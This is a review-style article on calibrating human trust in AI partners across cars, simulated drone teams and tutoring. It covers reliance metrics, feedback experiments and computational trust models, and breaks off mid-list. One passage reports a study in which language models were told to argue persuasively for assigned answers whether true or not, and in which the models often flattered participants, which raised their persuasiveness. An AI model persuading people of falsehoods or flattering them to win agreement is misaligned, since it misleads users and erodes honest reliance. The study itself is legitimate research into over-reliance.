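# Trust between people and AI partners in cars, simulations and tutoring: building, adjusting and repairing it in real time

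## What it means for a person and an AI partner to trust each other

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and it grew out of a worry that people relied on machines too much or too little. In the 1980s computers began to advise people on difficult decisions, and early studies found that users accepted the advice even when it was plainly wrong, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Some accidents, by contrast, happened because operators disregarded sound information from a control system. Researchers have since studied the same problem in robots, and then in AI systems that work alongside a person.

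In that kind of partnership there are two judgements to get right. The person keeps deciding how far to depend on the AI, while the AI, if designed to do so, keeps estimating how far it can depend on the person, such as whether a driver is watching the road or a pupil has understood fractions. Mutual trust is both judgements together, and each affects the other.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

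*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Much of the research on trust in machines uses this definition, which applies only when both conditions are met.

An older definition comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. The definition was written with managers and employees in mind. It fits a partly automated car poorly, because the paper treats monitoring as evidence that someone is declining to take a risk on the other party, and monitoring is the driver's job in such a car. Lee and See's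 definition of trust as an attitude fits machines better, since it leaves open what the person then does.

Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the advice, leaving the automation on or looking away. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Mayer and colleagues' account, a person weighs trust against the perceived risk of the situation and acts only if trust is greater. Lee and See add other influences, including workload and confidence in one's own skill. For example, an operator may trust a controller completely but have no time to switch it on. Trust and intended reliance can also differ sharply. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people put moral questions to an agent built on a GPT language model. They rated it highly for trustworthiness but had little intention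 of relying on such an agent in future.

Trustworthiness is a property of the partner, namely how well it actually performs a given task under given conditions. People have to infer it, and according to Mayer and colleagues they do so from three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Too little of one quality can undermine the others, as when a kindly mentor who does not understand the company damages a protégé's career.

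Ability is easy to attribute to a machine, but goodwill and principle seem to require intentions. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), McGrath, Duenser and colleagues explain how Lee and See dealt with this by redefining the three qualities as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, so judging its goodwill means judging theirs. Purpose matters in tutoring because a program built to keep pupils clicking could answer every question correctly and still be a bad partner for someone trying to learn.

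### Calibration, misuse and disuse

De Visser and colleagues draw a graph with the partner's actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and the person's perception of it on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. The person over-trusts the partner above the diagonal and under-trusts it below. Two arrows show how trust can be corrected. Trust dampening lowers it towards the diagonal from above, and trust repair raises it from below.

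The same graph shows that a person can leave the line without changing their mind. When heavy rain starts, the car's cameras see less and the point moves left, so a driver whose trust was right a minute ago now trusts the car too much.

Over-trust and under-trust are attitudes, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the behaviours that tend to go with them. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function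 without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

They report that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision warning catches 99 per cent of real hazards and goes off in 1 per cent of harmless moments, and that one moment in a thousand contains a hazard. In a thousand moments, the driver will hear about ten false alarms and one true one. A driver who expects the next warning to be false has therefore judged the device fairly accurately. Ignoring the warning may still be a mistake, since avoiding one crash is worth a lot of needless braking, but the mistake does not come from under-trust.

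Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a lane-keeping system handles 95 per cent of bends on dry roads and 60 per cent in heavy rain, and one bend in seven comes in heavy rain, so it handles 90 per cent overall. A driver who expects 90 per cent everywhere expects 5 points too little on dry roads and 30 points too much in heavy rain, where the mistake could kill them. This driver's trust doesn't follow changes in capability from moment to moment, so it lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity. People often lack functional specificity too, which means trusting each part of a system according to its own capability. In a drone-supervision experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe, four automated aids identified targets, and one of them was right only 70 per cent of the time. Participants who knew how each aid was performing still checked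 the three faultless aids more often than participants with four faultless aids did.

Engineers can turn the graph into a running calculation. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for adjusting trust during use, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, M, from an estimate of the person's trust, H, to give a gap at each moment t:

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ

A person is over-trusting if the gap exceeds a threshold τ, under-trusting if it falls below −τ, and calibrated otherwise. With τ at 0.10, the driver above is calibrated on dry roads (−0.05) but over-trusting in rain (+0.30). Riskier work calls for a smaller τ. The subtraction assumes that both quantities are on the same scale, but it is far from obvious that "5 out of 7" on a questionnaire can be compared with a success rate. Researchers also disagree about what the target is, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate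 trust in the literature.

### Why one questionnaire is not enough

Most studies have measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the session. Guo and Yang (2020) call this the snapshot view in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, and object that two people can report the same trust at one moment while their trust is changing in different ways.

Two drivers might both rate their trust in a car at 6 out of 10 after an hour, when its performance deserves an 8. One started at 3 and has gained trust as the car handled one junction after another. The other started at 9, saw the car brake hard for a shadow, and is still losing trust. The first driver will probably reach 8 without help, and a message meant to raise trust could push them past it. The second driver's trust needs to be repaired soon.

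Lee and See explain how a small initial difference in trust can grow into a large one. Two operators begin with slightly different levels of trust in an automatic controller, so one switches it on and the other works by hand. The first sees it succeed and comes to trust it much more. The second gets no such evidence, and their trust may decline.

The snapshot has a second fault. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still records trust as one overall self-report, although calibration depends on how that trust compares with what the system can do. The same high score can reflect warranted trust in a good system or too much trust in a poor one. Asking more often would help with the first fault, but a person busy with an urgent task has little attention to spare for rating scales.

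### The loop between the two judgements

Mayer and colleagues already had half of a loop in their model: the outcome of trusting someone feeds back into how trustworthy they seem next time. They noted that the model ran in one direction only, from one truster to one trusted party. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, close the circle. Their setting is a convoy in which a person drives the front truck and automated trucks follow. Broken into steps, the process goes like this:

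1. The AI acts. A following truck slows smoothly when the leader slows.
2. The driver sees the result.
3. The driver's trust in the follower rises.
4. Reliance changes with it: the driver checks on the follower less and drives more naturally.
5. The follower's sensors register steadier speed and steering.
6. Its software raises its estimate of the driver, and the truck acts on the new estimate by closing the gap, which saves fuel. The driver sees this too, and the process starts again from the second step.

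Each side's loss of trust can also feed the other's. An AI follower that drives erratically makes the driver defensive. The follower then rates the defensive driving as erratic and drops back, which annoys the driver even more. Li and colleagues describe the machine's trust as a reliability score, not a state of mind, and calculate it from the driver's consistency, compliance with rules and adaptation to conditions. Their evidence comes from a simulation, so it shows that the two judgements could reinforce each other under the simulation's assumptions. This has yet to be tested with real drivers.

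High trust on both sides is not always a good outcome, though Li and colleagues treat it as one. Each party's trust can raise the other's until both are well above what is deserved. Misplaced trust is hard to correct because trusting too much or too little reduces the evidence that would reveal the mistake. People who trust a controller too little leave it off and, as Lee and See observe, cannot then watch it work, while those who trust it too much check it less and miss the occasional fault. The AI's estimate of the person has the same weakness, since a car that takes control away from a driver it rates poorly gets less evidence of how that person drives.

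Telling people to pay more attention does not help much. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks nobody knew how to automate. One of these tasks is watching for rare failures, but even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Another is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual from someone whose skill has been fading from lack of practice. Both problems get worse as the automation improves.

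Lee and See doubted in 2004 that trust between people and machines had the symmetry of trust between people, who each know that the other is judging them. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in every case. How trustworthy participants thought they appeared affected their decision only when they believed the other operator was human. The controller did not assess participants, but an AI that scores a person and acts on the score restores some of the symmetry, and people may behave differently once they notice.

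### Three settings: a car, a simulated team and a tutor

How much a driver should trust a car that shares control depends first on what the car is designed to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes in plain language. At Level 0 the car only warns or briefly intervenes, at Level 1 it steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver remains fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives but the driver must take over on request, at Level 4 it needs no driver within a limited area, and Level 5 is full automation. When a Level 2 car is working well, it can feel like Level 3 or 4 to the driver, and over-trust often means treating it as one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Advanced Driver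 Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, says drivers of partly automated cars must supervise constantly and be ready to take control at any time. A driver who doesn't may crash. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver facing a sudden takeover has no such time to prepare.

Researchers can make an AI fail on purpose in a simulated team task, because the simulation keeps the essentials of real work without the danger. In the experiment whose data Guo and Yang used, each participant steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector helped, with its reliability set at 70, 80 or 90 per cent. A participant who trusts the detector too much stays on the steering display and misses any threats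 the detector fails to flag, while one who trusts it too little keeps switching over to check and steers worse. Participants received 10 dollars plus a bonus of up to 5, so too much trust lost them points and a little money. In real surveillance work, it would mean that a real threat went unnoticed. Both standard definitions of trust require that the person have something to lose, so an experiment with only a 5-dollar bonus at stake provides rather weak evidence about how people trust when their safety is at risk.

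Too much trust in an AI tutor can do harm even when the tutor is right. Besides learning something false from a wrong explanation, a pupil may finish an exercise and learn nothing by accepting a correct answer without working on it. Bainbridge saw this problem in control rooms, where operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking, and knowledge of the process develops only through use and feedback. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) sets calibrated trust as the goal for children working with an AI in a game, meaning that they take up useful suggestions but check and question doubtful ones. If a tutor estimates mastery from correct answers, copying also raises its estimate, so it moves on to harder material, which gives the pupil more reason to copy.

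## Telling whether a person relies on the AI too much or too little

A correct answer does not show whether a pupil worked it out or copied it from an AI tutor, just as a doctor's agreement with a computer's diagnosis does not show whether the doctor relied on it. Researchers therefore ask people to give their own answer before they see the advice.

### Answer first, advice second

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a clear version of the procedure. Their participants worked through 30 problems, which were school science questions for the general public and diagnoses from lists of symptoms for practising doctors. Each problem had four steps:

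1. The person gives their own answer.
2. The AI's answer appears, with a confidence score.
3. The person gives a final answer, which may or may not match the first.
4. The person learns the correct answer, then rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Only the problems on which the person and the AI first disagreed count. If they agreed from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the person leaned on the AI or simply kept to their own view. The disagreements yield three rates:

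- **Switch rate** is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of right advice that the person rejects.

Suppose Ana and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each. The AI is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Ana switches to the AI's answer on 50 of the 70 and 12 of the 30.

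Switch rate = (50 + 12) / 100 = 62%

Under-reliance = (70 − 50) / 70 = 29%

Over-reliance = 12 / 30 = 40%

Her switch rate looks healthy. The AI deserved to be followed 70 times and she followed it 62 times, so if anything she seems a little too cautious. Yet she accepted two in five of the wrong answers, and each time gave up a right answer of her own. Two other people with the same switch rate could behave quite differently:

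| Person | Switches when AI is right (of 70) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 30) | Switch rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right in the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 12 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 68 |
| Ben | 62 | 0 | 62% | 11% | 0% | 92 |
| Carla | 32 | 30 | 62% | 54% | 100% | 32 |

Ben can tell good advice from bad. Carla gets barely more questions right than the 30 she would have got by ignoring the AI. Ana gains a lot from the AI, but by choosing which advice to follow she gets two fewer right than the 70 she would have got by accepting all of it. Her two rates are also calculated from different numbers of questions, so although her over-reliance rate is higher, she got 12 questions wrong through over-reliance and 20 through under-reliance.

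An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it will be right when it disagrees with a person. In Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, people working alone were right 67 per cent of the time and one version of the AI was right 71 per cent of the time. If the two made their mistakes independently, the AI would be right in about 55 per cent of their disagreements, so someone who expected it to be right in 71 per cent of them would be overestimating it.

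Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten counted every problem, including those on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose Ana and the AI also agreed on another 100 questions, both were wrong on 20 of them, and she kept all her answers. Her behaviour hasn't changed, but under the broader definition her over-reliance rises from 40 to 64 per cent (32 of the AI's 50 wrong answers) and her under-reliance falls from 29 to 13 per cent (20 of its 150 right answers).

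The procedure may also change the behaviour it measures. Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, which makes them think about the question first. In ordinary use, people who ask an AI straight away skip that thinking, so they may over-rely on it more than they would in the laboratory.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have no record of a person's first answer and no agreed right answer. They then have to ask people about their trust, observe their behavior, or measure their physiological responses. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) compares the three approaches.

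Questionnaires are a cheap way to ask people directly how much they trust the AI. But giving one during a task interrupts the task, and giving one at the end relies on memory. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* adds that the outcome of the task can influence ratings given afterwards. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used their own scales more often than any established one, and that a very popular checklist is biased towards positive answers. A validated three-item scale is now available, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) recommends it for studies of calibration.

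Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. Doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Across the whole study, the correlation between trust and switch rate ran from 0.80 to 0.95, but the calculation pooled all the decisions that followed the same rating, which averages out the differences between people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.43 between questionnaire scores and agreement with the AI's advice, and negative correlations for the explanation conditions taken separately.

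An overall trust score also leaves out what people think the machine is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose its own target or to take control and lose points. Overall trust was not enough to predict their choice, which also depended on how capable they thought the drone was and how much risk they thought it would take.

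An advantage of measuring behaviour is that a computer can log every acceptance, check and takeover without disturbing anyone. But behaviour is hard to explain, because workload and risk also affect what people do. Kohn and colleagues note that some operators check the automation because they have too little to do. Slow reactions to a failure can be a sign of over-trust, but the evidence for that measure is mixed. In tasks where people can't give their own answer before the AI does, such as monitoring a machine, researchers can count how many of the machine's failures the operator catches. That comes closest to measuring over-reliance directly, but it only works if the machine fails.

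Bodily signals can be measured continuously without asking the person anything. Eye movements have the most obvious link to trust, since a person who doubts a system has reason to watch it. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, describe an experiment on automated parking in which people spent longer watching the system they said they trusted less. In another experiment, with a self-driving golf cart, heart rate, behaviour and ratings hardly agreed with one another. Heart rate changes slowly and also responds to stress and workload.

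Stites and colleagues recorded brain activity while people watched a simulated algorithm make mistakes. They expected an early brain response to vary, but it did not. A later response was stronger when the algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that this response reflects surprise. Surprise is a sensible clue to trust, but it can be measured only when the algorithm makes an error and researchers know exactly when it happened.

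### Whether people calibrate without help

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the correct answer after every problem, but people who ask an AI for advice in daily life often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in four experiments whose hypotheses and analyses they registered in advance.

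Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true. Over the first four conversations, it established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded them.

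In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, they followed the adviser 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. The adviser's record mattered, but most students still followed one they had just seen fail four times in a row, when guessing would have produced a switch about 40 per cent of the time. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The three figures were then 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so the record made no difference.

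Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each participant had answered correctly with most confidence (95 per cent on average), and by having the adviser always defend the wrong answer. With feedback, participants followed the adviser 67 per cent of the time if it had been right on every earlier question, and 21 per cent if it had been wrong on every one. Without feedback, they followed the previously right adviser 38 per cent of the time and the previously wrong one 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

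These figures show that people can learn which adviser to follow if they are told the results, but not that they can tell good advice from bad. Every switch on that fifth question was over-reliance, so the 67 per cent who switched gave up a correct answer they were nearly sure of to follow an adviser with a good record. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but, if anything, made them more likely to follow a rare mistake by the good one.

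Participants without feedback also had some ability to spot bad arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it won 81 per cent of the time if it was defending a true answer and 48 per cent if it was defending a false one. But people who had resisted a false answer did not become more wary of the adviser later. There was a similar mismatch between ratings and behaviour in Experiment 1, where participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it won 61 per cent of the final conversations. Judged by the questionnaire alone, these participants would have seemed suitably sceptical.

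Experiment 4 compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from another participant typing in the same chat window. Everyone received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 per cent of all conversations and with the human in 65 per cent. In the final conversation, they agreed with the AI 90 per cent of the time if its record was perfect and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was small (51 against 45 per cent). But the human advisers had to defend whatever answer they were assigned, often one they had rejected themselves, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. The experiment therefore shows that people defer more to a fluent AI than to an improvising stranger, but gives little evidence of how the AI would compare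 with a knowledgeable colleague.

In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, participants deferred to the AI in 83 per cent of disagreements and to the human adviser in 50 per cent. Reliance on the AI began high and fell when participants learned of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin wary and defer more as the AI proved reliable. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* also found that trust declined over 15 trials, but the decline was no longer significant after controlling for the experimental conditions. A high switch rate in a new user is therefore weak evidence that the AI has proved reliable.

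Flattery may be part of the explanation. Jones and colleagues had another language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. With other tactics held constant, the odds that the AI would win a disagreement were 1.8 times as high if it flattered the participant, and flattery in its opening message was associated with odds 2.5 times as high. The study did not assign flattery at random, so these figures cannot prove that it worked. GPT-5 also flattered far less than GPT-4.5 on comparable questions (8 per cent of conversations against 40) and was still highly persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which varied an AI adviser's warmth and how far it tailored its advice, 38 to 44 per cent of participants changed their decision in each condition. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, but the result counts against the idea that a pleasant manner explains most of an AI's persuasiveness.

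Two features of the experiments make it hard to say how badly people calibrate their trust in ordinary life. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and might have been more careful with money at stake. On the other hand, an adviser that is wrong every time should be much easier to recognize as unreliable than a commercial assistant that is wrong one time in twenty.

### Feedback and joint performance

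Poor calibration should lead to poor results, and to some extent it does. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Their 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found much the same (g = 0.64 and −0.23 respectively).

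Ana's scores follow the same pattern. She scored 30 alone, the AI scored 70, and together they scored 68. The pooled figures can't show whether people accepted too much wrong advice or rejected too much correct advice. Results also varied so much between studies that the averages predict little about any one task.

Lack of feedback may account for some of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 ever gave participants the correct answers. Without feedback, human–AI pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.17). With feedback, they did slightly better (g = 0.12), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice (g = −0.31 without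 feedback and 0.30 with it). An explanation probably helps most when people can find out afterwards whether it was any good.

None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues did assign it at random, so it is better evidence that feedback changes whom people follow. It remains doubtful that feedback also makes people better at spotting a single piece of bad advice. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants received feedback after every problem and still relied too much on the assistant when their trust was high, until the researchers changed what it showed them at those moments.

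### What drivers and learners get to see

Berger and colleagues note that people learn most from feedback when it is accurate and prompt. Drivers can see at once whether the car kept its lane on each bend, but nearly all of these outcomes are successes. If one system fails on one bend in 1,000 and another on one in 10,000, a driver has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 200 bends without a failure in the first car and a 98 per cent chance in the second. After a week without a failure, the driver knows very little about which of the two they own.

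The finding that people calibrate when they have feedback applies only partly to driving. Participants in the feedback conditions of Jones and colleagues' experiments received clear feedback after every conversation. Drivers who take over early or look away miss some outcomes, and they may get no clear feedback before the failure that causes a crash.

An AI's good record at one task can also mislead people about its ability at another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) leaves open whether good advice from a car's assistant leads people to expect too much of the car's driving. It recommends looking at what drivers delegate, how they monitor the car and how they respond to its limits, rather than at favourable ratings. Trust ratings may also partly reflect how smooth the ride felt, and a car can drive smoothly even when it has failed to detect a hazard. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset of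 trust ratings that passengers gave during automated drives, trust fell as discomfort rose.

The experiments without feedback closely resemble learners' real situation. The AI persuaded the participants, undergraduates answering science and reasoning questions, about 89 per cent of the time when they felt unsure, and learners usually ask about things they are unsure of. If an explanation is wrong, nothing on the screen contradicts it, and learners can't tell from an exam mark several weeks later which explanation was at fault. Distrust may not protect them, since students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but still relied on it heavily. Among Jones and colleagues' participants, those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated their knowledge of the subject highly were not. A tutor that marks each exercise immediately gives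 learners something closer to the feedback condition, provided that the marks don't come from the same AI that gave the explanation.

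## Estimating a person's trust from moment to moment

Asking people to rate their trust interrupts their work, and a single glance or heartbeat can mean several things. A car that adapts to its driver's trust therefore has to estimate that trust between ratings, and engineers usually give it a model of how trust changes. The system starts with a rough estimate, updates it after each event, and corrects it when the person gives a rating or does something that reveals their trust.

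Guo and Yang based their model on three regularities from earlier experiments:

1. Trust depends strongly on what it was a moment ago.
2. Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
3. Trust settles as a person gains experience with the same machine.

### Counting successes and failures

The model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience of the machine and β for bad. Predicted trust is the good experience as a share of the whole:

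trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each rating between 0 and 1 is, and the formula gives the distribution's average.

Suppose that w_s is 20 and w_f is 50, as in an illustration by Guo and Yang, and that a driver starts with α at 100 and β at 50.

| What happens | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
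| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| One success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| One failure instead | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| That failure, then five successes | 200 | 100 | 0.67 |

A success raises trust by 4 points out of 100 and a failure lowers it by 17, so the driver needs five successes to recover from one failure. In general, the number needed is (w_f / w_s) × (α / β), which here is 2.5 × 2. If a driver's trust is 0.90, α is nine times as large as β, so the driver would need 23 successes.

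The example shows all three regularities. First, each new value of trust depends on the old totals. Second, a failure moves this driver's trust more than a success does, as long as trust is above about 0.32. Below that, a success moves it more, which makes sense because someone who expects the machine to fail learns little from seeing it fail again. Third, each outcome changes trust less as the totals grow. After 100 tasks with 90 successes, α is 1,900 and β is 550, and the next failure lowers trust by less than 2 points instead of 17.

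The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an average task adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to α and 0.1 × 50 = 5 to β. After enough tasks the starting totals hardly matter, and trust approaches

18 / (18 + 5) = 0.78

If successes and failures had equal weight, trust would settle at 0.90, the machine's true reliability. When a person gives failures more weight, their trust settles below the machine's reliability, and longer use doesn't close the gap. With a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, this driver's trust would settle at 0.48.

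Whether 0.78 counts as under-trust depends on whether it measures the success rate the driver expects or how much they trust the machine. The gap is −0.12, so a system using the CRiDiT rule with a threshold of 0.10 would classify the driver as under-trusting and might try to raise their trust. That would be right if the driver expected the machine to succeed 78 per cent of the time. But the model predicts ratings on a trust scale, and a person may know the success rate and still give a lower rating because failures have serious consequences. One way to find out whether the driver underestimates the machine is to ask what share of tasks they expect it to get right. Participants in the drone experiment did rate the drones' reliability separately from their own trust, but Guo and Yang fitted the model to the trust ratings alone.

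A designer could avoid the problem of scale by comparing a driver's trust with 0.78, the level it would eventually reach under that driver's own weights. But everyone would then count as calibrated in the long run, including people who expect too little of the machine.

### Testing the Beta model

To predict a new person's trust, the system needs that person's two starting totals and two weights. Guo and Yang tested whether it could find them, using data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every trial. They treated each participant in turn as a newcomer:

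1. They fitted the four numbers to each of the other 38 people to learn which values were typical.
2. They took the newcomer's first ten ratings and found the numbers that explained them best without being too unusual.
3. From then on, they predicted trust from the detector's successes and failures. They refitted the numbers each time the newcomer gave another rating, which was every tenth trial.

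The root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. An older time-series model by Lee and Moray had an error of 0.101 on the same data. The fitted value of w_f was larger than that of w_s for most people, which also supported the second regularity.

This system still needed nearly 20 ratings in 100 trials. When newcomers gave a rating every second trial, the error fell to 0.059, and when they gave one every 25th trial, it rose to 0.085. Extending the training session from 5 trials to 40 made less difference, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. The test shows that the model can estimate trust between ratings, but not that a record of successes and failures would be enough without any ratings. Guo and Yang also didn't compare the model with the simplest alternative, assuming that trust is still whatever the person last reported.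 Since most participants' trust settled down, that guess might be hard to improve on.

Guo and Yang then used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into three types, based on their average trust and how badly the model predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the three regularities, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout, whatever the detector did. Four of the 39 participants almost always gave very low ratings, and good performance alone would not win them over. The oscillators are harder to interpret because prediction error was one of the two measures used for sorting, so the label may mean little more than that the model predicted their trust poorly.

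The model assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, which is a serious limitation in a car. In the example above, after 100 tasks, five failures in a row would lower predicted trust only from 0.78 to 0.70. A driver whose car had just failed on five wet bends would surely lose more trust than that. The model also requires every outcome to be a clear success or failure. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) removes this restriction by updating the estimate at every time step from a continuous performance score. Its method learns the scoring rule from data, so the designer doesn't have to write one by hand.

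### Using the person's behaviour as evidence

The Beta model does not account for what the person does. If a supervisor takes over a drone that is flying well, that is a sign of low trust, but the model would record another success and raise its trust estimate.

OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, does use such signs. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) lists its inputs as the robot's task performance and failure rate, and how often the person intervenes. OPTIMo is meant for teams in which a human supervisor occasionally takes over to help a robot worker (Xu, 2016, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*).

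OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model in which a hidden quantity changes step by step and affects things that can be observed. The hidden quantity here is trust. The robot's performance predicts how trust will change, and the person's interventions and ratings then provide evidence of how it did change. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the second part. Suppose the system puts the probability that a supervisor's trust is high at 70 per cent. Supervisors with high trust intervene in 10 per cent of intervals and those with low trust in 40 per cent. If this supervisor intervenes, the probability of high trust becomes

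(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.37

OPTIMo estimates trust on a scale divided into many small steps, rather than only as "high" or "low". A robot can also use such an estimate to plan its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) demonstrates this with a robot that helps clear a table.

Guo and Yang found that OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, almost twice that of the Beta model. But they had removed OPTIMo's behavioural inputs, which are the main reason to choose it, so that all the models would use the same data. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that most trust models suit one kind of task or robot, and that there is no common scale for comparing their accuracy. The choice between OPTIMo and the Beta model depends on what the system can observe. The Beta model suits tasks that have separate, clear outcomes and give the person few ways to intervene,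 while OPTIMo suits tasks where a supervisor intervenes fairly often.

In a car, evidence about trust arrives continually, but each piece is unreliable. Engineers often use a Kalman filter to track something from readings like these. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues built one to estimate drivers' trust, and Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list its inputs as eye movements, time spent using the automation, performance on a second task, and the car's correct, false and missed warnings. In the simulator, drivers could search a screen for a letter Q among many Os while the car drove itself, but had to take over when there was an obstacle in the road. The filter works in three steps:

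1. It predicts the change in trust from the latest event. Trust usually rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed obstacle.
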